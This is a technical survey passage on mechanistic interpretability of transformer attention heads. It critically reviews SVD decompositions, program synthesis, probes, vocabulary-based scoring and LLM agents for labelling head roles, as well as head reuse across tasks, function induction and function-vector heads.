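A list of relations can only reveal roles that somebody thought of. Elhelo and Geva therefore built a second procedure that starts from the head. The obvious approach is to look up the largest entries in $M$, but these tend to involve tokens with unusually large embeddings, and they may all come from the rows of a few tokens. Instead, the researchers looked for the tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most, using the ratio

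$$\sigma_s = \frac{\lVert e_s W_{VO}\rVert}{\lVert e_s\rVert}.$$

They took the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, listed the five highest entries in each token's row, and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear".

Some heads implement mappings that are easy to recognise but were not on the list of 20 relations. L16H11 in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". L15H3 in the same model maps historical names to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to "1943" and "Confederate" to "1863". L26H2 in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

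GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in the two models. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last ones. Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. For 80% of them, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the errors, it had described a pattern that the students couldn't see.

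If 20% of the answers are wrong and 87% of those are invented patterns, about 17% of all heads have a description of something that isn't there. That lowers the share with a real, correctly detected pattern from 62% to about 45%. When there was a pattern, the descriptions were usually good. GPT-4o noticed 95% of the patterns that the students saw, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

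Each head still gets a single list and, in most cases, a single description. If a head had one role for 25 of the 30 tokens and another for the remaining five, GPT-4o's description would probably cover only the first role.

### Splitting a head into directions

Another approach divides the weights into parts before anyone tries to describe them. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, writes each of a head's two circuits as a sum of simple terms:

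$$W_Q^{\top}W_K = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad W_O W_V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \omega_i\, o_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The singular vectors $q_i$, $k_i$, $o_i$ and $v_i$ are directions in the residual stream. Within each of these four sets, the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The singular values $\lambda_i$ and $\omega_i$ are never negative and give the strength of each term. If the current token's residual stream is $x$ and an earlier token's is $y$, the attention score before scaling is

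$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)(k_i\cdot y).$$

Each pair of directions adds to the attention score the product of its strength, the current token's component along the query direction, and the earlier token's component along the key direction. Suppose a head has two pairs, with strengths 5 and 3. The current token has components 0.1 and 2 along $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the earlier token has components 0.2 and 1.5 along $k_1$ and $k_2$. The first pair adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the score and the second adds 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. Nearly all of the score comes from the second pair, although the first is stronger in the weights.

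Similarly, in the OV circuit, the head reads the component of $y$ along $v_i$ and writes in the direction $o_i$. If each pair stands for something recognisable, one head can have several descriptions, and one can see which applies on a given text.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applied this to the name mover L9H6. A mask was trained to switch off as many singular directions as possible throughout GPT-2 small while keeping its output on a task similar to the full model's. When the task was completing a name, about 9% of the directions were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. In L9H6, one of the important directions separates names from verbs such as "went" and "gave". Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third picks out the first token of the text.

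The paper presents these as independent computations within one head. But the two directions that respond to names could equally well be parts of one role, since a head has to recognise names to move them. The third may only reflect heads' common tendency to attend to the first token when nothing else matches. The researchers also acknowledge they haven't established what each direction contributes causally.

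Singular vectors don't necessarily correspond to features, the directions a model uses to represent recognisable properties of the text. The decomposition forces singular vectors to be perpendicular, but features don't have to be. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when the two coincide. They trained a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with an attention head that should attend to an earlier token when the current token contains feature 0 and the earlier one contains feature 1. After training, the QK circuit had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features.

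They also proved a version of this result. If the features are the columns of $X$ for the current token and $Y$ for the earlier one, and the head should respond only to the pair $x_1, y_1$, the best possible QK circuit is proportional to

$$\big[(XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1\big]\,\big[(YY^{\top})^{-1}y_1\big]^{\top}.$$

When the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors are exactly $x_1$ and $y_1$. With several pairs, the features relevant to the head move apart during training until they are nearly perpendicular, so each pair can have its own singular vectors. In a larger toy model, this worked for 20 pairs at once.

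Real features are spread unevenly. Franco and colleagues measured the deviation in GPT-2, using directions from sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features) as stand-ins for the true ones. The deviation was between 10 and 55 depending on the layer. Their theorem about approximate alignment requires a value below 0.5, so it doesn't cover GPT-2. A simulation provides better evidence. When they distorted the toy features to a similar degree, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

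Nobody knows the true features in a real model, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then only a few terms in the sum should account for the head's preference for one token over the others. For heads involved in completing a name in Pythia-160M, one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough. The effect developed during training. It disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot produce the result on their own. The biggest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values.

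All of these prompts came from the same name task. A head that needs only two directions there could use different ones on other tasks, as one would expect if it had several roles. A head can also separate only a limited number of pairs. When Franco and colleagues gave a toy head more pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared a single pair of singular vectors, so the head could no longer separate them.

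### The "Halloween" head

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used singular vectors to describe all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B automatically. The researchers took the top three directions of each type in every head. Reversing the signs of both $q_i$ and $k_i$ leaves the circuit unchanged, so a pair can match one thing on its positive side and another on its negative side. They therefore treated each sign as a separate candidate, which gave 24 per head. For each candidate, they searched five million tokens of text for the 16 examples where it was most active, and had a language model describe what those examples had in common.

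L11H25 received these descriptions, among others:

| Direction | Description (shortened) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| $q_2$ | words about festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| $k_2$ | months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| $-v_1$ | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| $-v_2$ | pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

When "pumpkin" comes after "Halloween", the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". The researchers think it then adds information about Halloween to "pumpkin", which marks it as a decoration rather than a vegetable. They also report that other directions in this head deal with "position localization". Someone who had found the head through a text about Halloween would have missed these directions.

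To test the description, Cho and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero, which removes the pair $q_2, k_2$ and leaves the rest of the head intact. The attention from "pumpkin" weakened, as expected. This confirms that the pair is responsible for the attention in that text, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because the attention score is a sum and deleting a large term has to change it. They didn't measure whether the model's predictions changed, so the result supports the label's claim about attention but not its claim about the effect.

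The F1 scores in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. To calculate them, the researchers gave a language model the description and 28 texts, 8 of which activated the direction, and asked it to pick out those 8. F1 combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of the 8 that it found. Picking all 28 would score 0.44. The other 20 texts were random, so a vague description such as "holidays" could score as well as a precise one.

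Even a high score doesn't show that a direction matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the resulting directions scored about as well as descriptions of directions from trained models. A language model can evidently find something in common among the texts that activate an arbitrary direction. Cho and colleagues accept this point, and base their argument on the ablations and on singular vectors coming from the weights. Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing scores with a random baseline. The random rotation in Franco and colleagues' experiment would be a natural baseline here.

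Coverage is another problem. Many directions in Llama 3.2-1B had descriptions that scored zero, perhaps because those directions represent something more abstract than particular words. The three strongest directions also may not matter most, since the directions with the smallest singular values often made the largest contributions on the name task.

The number of descriptions also doesn't show how many roles a head has, because the procedure produces the same number of candidates for every head, and four of those for L11H25 describe its holiday behaviour. The decomposition doesn't link the two circuits either. If a head attends to a token because of $q_2$ and $k_2$, it still reads that token through all of its $v$ directions at once, so a holiday match could also carry information unrelated to holidays.

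## Programs, probes and language-model agents that assign roles

GPT-4o described heads from their weights as the last step of a fixed analysis. Other role detectors rely more on a trained model, which may write code that imitates a head, learn to recognise a type of task from the head's output, or choose and run its own experiments.

### Programs that imitate a head

Descriptions in ordinary language are hard to test because someone has to decide what they imply. A common solution is to have a second language model predict a component's activations from the description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that in the best-known study of this kind only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more. A low score could also mean that the second model predicted badly from an accurate description.

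A program avoids this problem, since anyone can run it and compare the result with the head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write one for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2 3B. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran each model on simple stories and recorded the attention patterns of every head.
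2. They kept the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and summarised them in a prompt as pairs of tokens.
3. They asked a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full attention pattern. The function could use standard language-processing libraries, for example to find the subject of a verb.
4. They scored the function, showed the language model the sentences on which it did best and worst, and asked for one revision.
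5. They kept whichever version scored higher on new stories.

This cost about $150 in total. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the real attention pattern $A$ and the predicted pattern $\hat A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

Suppose that at one position a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to the previous token and 0.1 to the current one. A program that always attends to the first token predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values in each pair of actual and predicted weights sum to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. A program that always attends to the previous token scores 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. If the model depends on this head for what it reads from the previous token, the previous-token program is the more useful description despite its lower score.

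The best program for each head had an average IoU of 0.69 in GPT-2, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in Llama-3.2 3B, although the paper's appendix gives 0.61 and 0.67 for the first two. Because attention weights sum to one, a score of 0.69 means the program puts roughly 82% of the attention in the right place. BERT's heads were much harder to imitate. Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with size because heads in larger models are more specialised. But the number of programs could also raise the scores, since each head could be matched with any program written for its model, and the two larger models had nearly five times as many programs as GPT-2.

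For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for the head itself. Using the best program instead of the original raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama, which are larger gains than one would expect from choosing among many similar programs. Many of the original programs were therefore poor descriptions, even though the language model was given the head's own attention patterns when it wrote them. Researchers should compare a description that looks reasonable for one head with those written for other heads before using it as a label.

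Many of the well-fitted heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token, especially in the early layers. Hayes and colleagues warn that this category can hide large differences, because some of these heads occasionally do something else. Those exceptions have little effect on IoU. If a head attends only to the first token at 95% of positions and only to some other token at the remaining 5%, a program that always predicts the first token still scores 0.90.

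### Replacing heads with their programs

Hayes and colleagues also inserted the programs into the running models. Each program supplied a head's attention pattern, while the head's own OV circuit still determined what it wrote. The experiment therefore tests whether the model performs well enough with the predicted attention, but not whether anyone understands what the head writes.

They replaced the best-fitted heads first. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT. With programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. Wrong-category programs are an easy baseline to beat, because a head that normally attends to the first token and does nothing may now copy irrelevant material from elsewhere. Against zero ablation, a harder baseline,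 the programs did better at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The researchers attribute this to the first replaced heads being mostly attention sinks, which the model hardly needs.

On six question-answering benchmarks, the models lost little accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced. The paper concludes that the method can almost completely capture the functional role of that share of heads. This is too strong, because a benchmark can't confirm a head's label if deleting the head has little effect on accuracy. In GPT-2, deleting the same heads gave nearly identical results until about half were gone, and in TinyLlama until about a third were.

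The programs also receive only the text. L10H7, the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, attends to whatever token the model is about to predict, so an accurate program for it would have to predict the next token itself.

### Probes for "cognitive functions"

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at the University of Melbourne, used probes to link heads to functions borrowed from cognitive science.

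Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, studied language models. GPT-4o split 570 reasoning questions into 3,402 subquestions and assigned each to one of eight functions, such as retrieval, knowledge recall or calculation. Human annotators then checked the results. As a model answered each subquestion, the researchers averaged every head's output over the five most important tokens of the answer, and trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs. They ranked the heads by

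$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial x_h}\cdot x_h\right],$$

where $x_h$ is the vector for head $h$ and $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's score for function $c$. A high value means that the head's output pushes the classifier towards that function. It measures how much the head matters to the classifier, which isn't necessarily how much it matters to the language model.

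Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, applied the idea to models that also take images. They trained a separate probe for each head and function to distinguish subquestions with that function from an equal number of others. For each function, they selected the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the heads selected for at least one function were selected for several.

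That is less overlap than chance would produce. Picking 10% of heads at random for each of eight functions would give 57% of heads at least one function and 19% two or more, so about 33% of the selected heads would have several. The low overlap fits the researchers' claim that different functions depend on partly separate heads. But the 18% doesn't estimate how many heads have several roles, because a head that contributed equally to all eight functions wouldn't help the probes distinguish them and might not be selected for any. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one function per head, although a head may have several functions or change function with context.

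Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, let a subquestion have several functions. For example, "Where is the dog located relative to the horse?" requires both spatial perception and recognising the animals. They found fewer important heads for spatial functions than for the others. When they added boxes and masks around the objects in the images, the number of spatial heads rose in both of the models they illustrate. The weights had not changed, so the label "spatial head" must depend partly on the images used to assign it.

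All three studies also attached the average output of every head in the layer to each head's vector. A probe can therefore succeed by using information from the whole layer, even if the head it is supposed to describe contributes little.

### Why decodable information need not be used

If a previous-token head copies digits from one position to the next in an arithmetic problem, a probe could easily detect from the head's output that the model is doing arithmetic. But the head would copy words in a poem in the same way. The information is in the output because of what the head reads, not because the head calculates anything.

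Later components may also not use what a head writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes some decodable information as "leftover" from earlier processing. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could decode the count from the objects' positions in the last layer, but patching those positions had no effect on the answer. Patching them in the middle layers did change the answer, although the count was hard to decode there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that matter only to a probe with features that also matter to the model's output. Ablating the features that matter to both changed the output substantially more often.

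The cognitive-function studies therefore also masked the heads they had found, by scaling the heads' outputs down to almost zero. In Llama-3.1 8B, masking the retrieval heads left only 8% of answers to retrieval questions close to the original, compared with 85% for random heads. The retrieval heads may not be specific to retrieval, however, because masking them also left only 33% of answers to knowledge-recall questions close to the original. Masking the heads labelled for knowledge recall left 38%, so by this measure the retrieval heads mattered slightly more for recall than the recall heads did. On a second measure of answer quality, the recall heads mattered more, and in Qwen3-8B they were more specific on both measures.

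The effects of masking don't always extend to other tests of the same function. When the heads for high-level visual perception in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were masked, its accuracy on a set of questions about images stayed at 55%. But masking the mathematics heads in InternVL3-8B lowered accuracy on visual arithmetic from 93% to 13%. Huang points out that accuracy near zero can't fall much further, so it can't be used to compare two interventions that both break the model.

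### Scoring heads with lists of words

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) analyzes heads without training a classifier. It collects a head's outputs over many texts and approximates them as weighted sums of unembedding vectors, so it considers only directions that can directly change the next-token prediction. The algorithm picks the token whose vector best matches the outputs, refits the weights, and repeats this on whatever remains unexplained.

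In Mistral-7B, the first five tokens for L25H14 were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". For L24H20 they were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". Choosing a label from these lists still requires some judgement. The researchers call L18H27 a politics head, but the first token on its list is "COVID".

To score a head for a chosen concept, they allow only the vectors of words on a prepared list and measure how much of the variation in the head's output these can explain. In essence, the score is

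$$1-\frac{\lVert H-WD\rVert^2}{\lVert H\rVert^2},$$

where each row of $H$ is the head's output on one text, the rows of $D$ are the unembedding vectors of the listed words, and $W$ contains the fitted weights. Unlike the weight-based relation scores, this depends on what the head wrote on particular texts. The same head can also score highly for several lists.

The researchers tested the scores on trivia questions by reversing the sign of the outputs of the heads that scored highest for country names. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer was a country, while performance on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads had little effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method, the average logit they gave to country names, hurt performance on both kinds of question equally. This is good evidence that the score finds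 heads specific to a concept. It doesn't show how much those heads normally contribute, because reversing a head removes its usual contribution and also pushes the model away from the answer.

### Agents that investigate a circuit

An agent can combine several kinds of evidence, much as Wang and colleagues did by hand. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already analysed, including the name-completion circuit. The agent also received 20 prompts for each task. It could inspect each component's attention patterns, project its outputs onto the vocabulary and patch its activations, using these prompts or others it wrote itself. It used these tools about 14 times per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

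The instructions required the agent to give each component one "unified hypothesis" that explained most of the prompts, and to put every component into a group. An agent that found two unrelated behaviours in one component would therefore have to merge them or leave one out.

To score the agent's descriptions, GPT-5 matched each one to a published description for that circuit. The agent did fairly well by this measure, but no better than Claude did when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The measure has several problems.

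Some of the published labels are doubtful. In a Llama-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box, earlier researchers had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object. When Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of them, and L14H13 did so in 2%. An agent scored against these labels could therefore lose points for describing L14H13 accurately. The earlier researchers also assigned three different roles to one head, L11H23.

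Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. Claude could list the heads in the name-completion circuit and their functions from memory, without any experiments. To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled values. Performance fell sharply once the noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't relying only on memory. With less noise, performance hardly changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled the gaps from memory.

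A conclusion can also count as a match and still be wrong about the head's scope. In one run, the agent concluded that the name mover L9H9 is specialised for human names and finds the recipient in social interactions, which is close enough to "name mover" to count as a match. But L9H9 also shows induction-like attention on repeated random tokens, which involve no people or recipients.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They swapped the QK and OV circuits of each pair of heads separately and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the heads. By this measure, groups made by human experts were more coherent than random ones on the name task, scoring 0.21 compared with −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03. Groups with higher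 scores agreed more closely with the experts' groups on that task (a rank correlation of 0.74), but not on the version of the task in Pythia-160M (0.03). The swaps used only prompts from the task, so two heads could be interchangeable on those prompts and differ on all others.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided doubtful labels by testing agents on small transformers trained to follow known programs. The 84 circuits contain 163 components, 43 of them attention components. Agents based on four different models chose the right one of five broad categories for 67% to 79% of components, while always choosing the most common category would have been right for 44%. The agents' detailed descriptions were weaker, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.

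The agents built on the three stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without errors, though better coding models should reduce this problem. It is harder to make an agent run the right experiment. On a subset of 31 circuits, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified the overall task as often as the researchers' structured agent, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four. On an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3 8B, the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro described seven of ten components wrongly, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

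### What would count as a wrong label

A program is the easiest of these descriptions to prove wrong, because it predicts a head's attention at every position in any text, and another program can turn out to be more accurate. But the label it supports describes only attention, so the same program could perfectly predict the attention of both a name mover and a negative name mover.

A probe's accuracy can't show that a head's label is wrong. Low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple, and accuracy can be high even if the head plays no part in the function. Only an intervention can count against the label, for example if masking "recall heads" damages recall no more than masking heads with another label. Even with interventions, probes can only find functions that the researchers included, as with templates and lists of relations.

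Evaluations of agents differ in what they count as a wrong label. In Haklay and colleagues' main test, a label is wrong if it differs from the published description, even if that description is itself wrong, while in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, a label is wrong if it differs from the program the circuit was trained to follow. The program is a much more reliable standard, but it assigns only one role to each component, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would notice a second.

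## The same head in different tasks and at different stages of training

A head that matters for two tasks may do the same job in both, or its job may change with the task. It may also perform the same operation in both but help in one and hurt in the other. Copy suppression in L10H7, for example, helps on web text but hurts on the name task. A list of the heads that matter for each task doesn't show which case applies, so researchers have to check what the head reads and writes in each one.

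### Copying names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with one about coloured objects. A typical prompt gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on the coloured-objects task.

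Path patching revealed similar circuits for the two tasks. In both, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy one of several candidates to the output. In the name task, the repeated word is "John", and S-inhibition heads make the mover heads attend to it less. In the colour task, the repeated word is "pencil", and "content gatherer" heads pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about.

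The two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. The other seven are three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head, found only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers, found only in the colour circuit. The shared mover heads, such as L15H14 and L16H15, copy names in one task and colours in the other, so they seem to have one function that is broader than the label "name mover" suggests.

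The 78% overlap isn't typical of two arbitrary tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task after noticing that it seemed to require the same strategy as the name task. In GPT-2 medium's circuit for picking a year later than a given one, only 3 of the 18 components also appeared in the name circuit and 4 in the colour circuit. In its circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 of the 16 components appeared in both.

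The overlap may also shrink in larger models. In a preliminary check of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of the ten heads from the name task in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the colour task, though they were not among the most important there, which suggests that a head can perform the same function in both tasks without being part of both circuits.

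GPT-2 medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active but attended to all three colours instead of only the wrong ones. Patching other activations into these heads improved the logit difference by 1–3%, so the heads were slightly harmful.

The researchers then forced the S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head, L19H1, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, compared with 81.5% when they changed only the S-inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only L19H1.

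These figures don't show how well the model could do by itself, since the experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The result for L19H1 is unsurprising, because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition result is more informative because, after the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between S-inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, although GPT-2 medium doesn't use it effectively for colours.

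Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish between whether a head attends to a relation between words, whether the task needs that attention, and whether the task benefits from more of it. In these terms, the colour task doesn't need the S-inhibition heads but benefits when they attend to the right places. The translation models they studied contain "general-purpose" heads, which improve performance when forced to attend to any of several relations. How much a head normally attended to a relation didn't reliably predict whether more attention would help. That a head can serve several tasks is therefore weak evidence that it normally does.

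### Function induction

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found heads that carry an operation from one part of a prompt to another. They gave Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and tested whether it would complete "3+3=" with 7. They propose that the model does this in three steps:

1. At each example's answer, previous-token heads attend to the "=" before it and register that the answer differs from the expected one.
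2. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and write the operation "add one".
3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

The first two steps resemble the induction mechanism, except that the heads pass on an operation instead of a token. To test this account, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on a prompt containing ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

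The ablation would have had the same effect if the heads only detected that something was unusual about the sums. The researchers therefore added the heads' outputs to the model's runs on prompts like "2=2, 3=", where it would normally answer 3. L39H7 promoted the next digit, L32H1 promoted all larger digits, and L24H9 suppressed the original one. The combined output of nine heads, the original six and three weaker ones, added one to the answer. This is good evidence that the heads carry the operation, but each contributes only part of it.

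Ablating the same six heads also substantially lowered accuracy on four other tasks: adding two to each sum, shifting the answers to multiple-choice questions by one letter, shifting letters in a cipher, and adding in base 8. On the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, the model still got some answers right, so other heads must contribute there.

The base-8 results show how easily a head can be mislabeled based on one task. The model seems to add in base 10 and then adjust the digits. When both digits needed adjusting, as in 13 + 35 = 50, it changed both in only 16 of 100 cases. When neither digit did, it changed one digit in 7 of 100 cases. With the six heads ablated, it never adjusted either digit. Someone who started with this task might have called the heads "base-8 heads", but they seem to supply a shift that the model often applies in the wrong cases.

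All the tasks include a shift by design, so they can't show whether the heads also do something unrelated to shifting. Even for shifts, the heads' contributions vary. L25H13, for example, mainly writes shifts of two, but when the required shift is one, it helps by suppressing the unshifted answer.

### Function vectors and few-shot learning

Few-shot learning means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, as the model does with the altered sums. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs represent such a task. Summing their average outputs on, say, antonym prompts gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it processes a prompt without examples can make it produce antonyms.

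To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer, and $\bar h_t$ the head's average output for task $t$, the function-vector score is

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

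If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.12, the score is 0.07. In GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the answers in the examples. Only some of them also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens. Function induction heads may be a special case of function-vector heads, but Ye and colleagues found no overlap between the two published sets in Llama-2 7B. The function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads are all before layer 20.

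Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They selected the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two groups are less distinct than the small overlap suggests.

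Because heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, ablating one group can remove part of the other's function. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ablated high-scoring induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, removing the induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads still hurt it considerably. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

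This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because they measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above about 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The two groups of heads contribute to different things that researchers have both called in-context learning.

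The comparison also favours function-vector heads somewhat, because their score measures their effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score only measures attention. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to select and test the heads, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their results also don't show that induction heads are useless for learning from a prompt, since smaller models needed them for the synthetic hierarchical sequences described earlier.

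### Writers and cancellers

Some heads that respond to the examples in a prompt push the model away from the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, calls these heads cancellers and the heads that support the right answer writers. (This is not the Wang who led the work on name movers.)

Wang gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth pair. The labels, A and B, followed a hidden rule. In the "hierarchical" family of rules, A might mean that the numbers sum to more than 7. In the "modular" family, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

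Wang chose as candidates the heads whose direct logit attribution depended on the labels in the examples, plus those with the largest attributions overall. Wang then took pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules, patched each head's direct path to the output, and calculated how much of the difference between the two prompts this restored. Heads that restored at least 5% are writers, and heads that moved the output at least 5% in the opposite direction are cancellers. In Pythia-410M on hierarchical rules, the writer L15H5 scored 31% and the canceller L11H4 scored −22%.

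Wang then ablated whole groups on 500 new prompts per setting. The first three columns of results give the change in the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats:

| Model and rules | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, hierarchical | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
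| 1B, hierarchical | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| 1.4B, hierarchical | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| 410M, modular | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 1B, modular | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 1.4B, modular | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The directions are consistent, and the first row shows how ablating all the task-related heads together could make them look irrelevant. The improvements in accuracy are harder to interpret. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the models could barely do these tasks before any ablation. If Wang drew the numbers and divisors evenly, always answering "not divisible" would be right about 71% of the time on the modular rules. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy just by making the model favour one label. Replacing the writers with their average outputs did raise accuracy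 on modular rules in all three models, although the writers are supposed to support the right answer.

Wang tested whether the roles transfer by applying each group of heads to the other family of rules. Writers still helped and cancellers still hurt, but both families use the labels A and B, so the heads might be responding to the labels rather than the rules. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affect natural-language ones, but both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads could be processing the evidence or just the answer.

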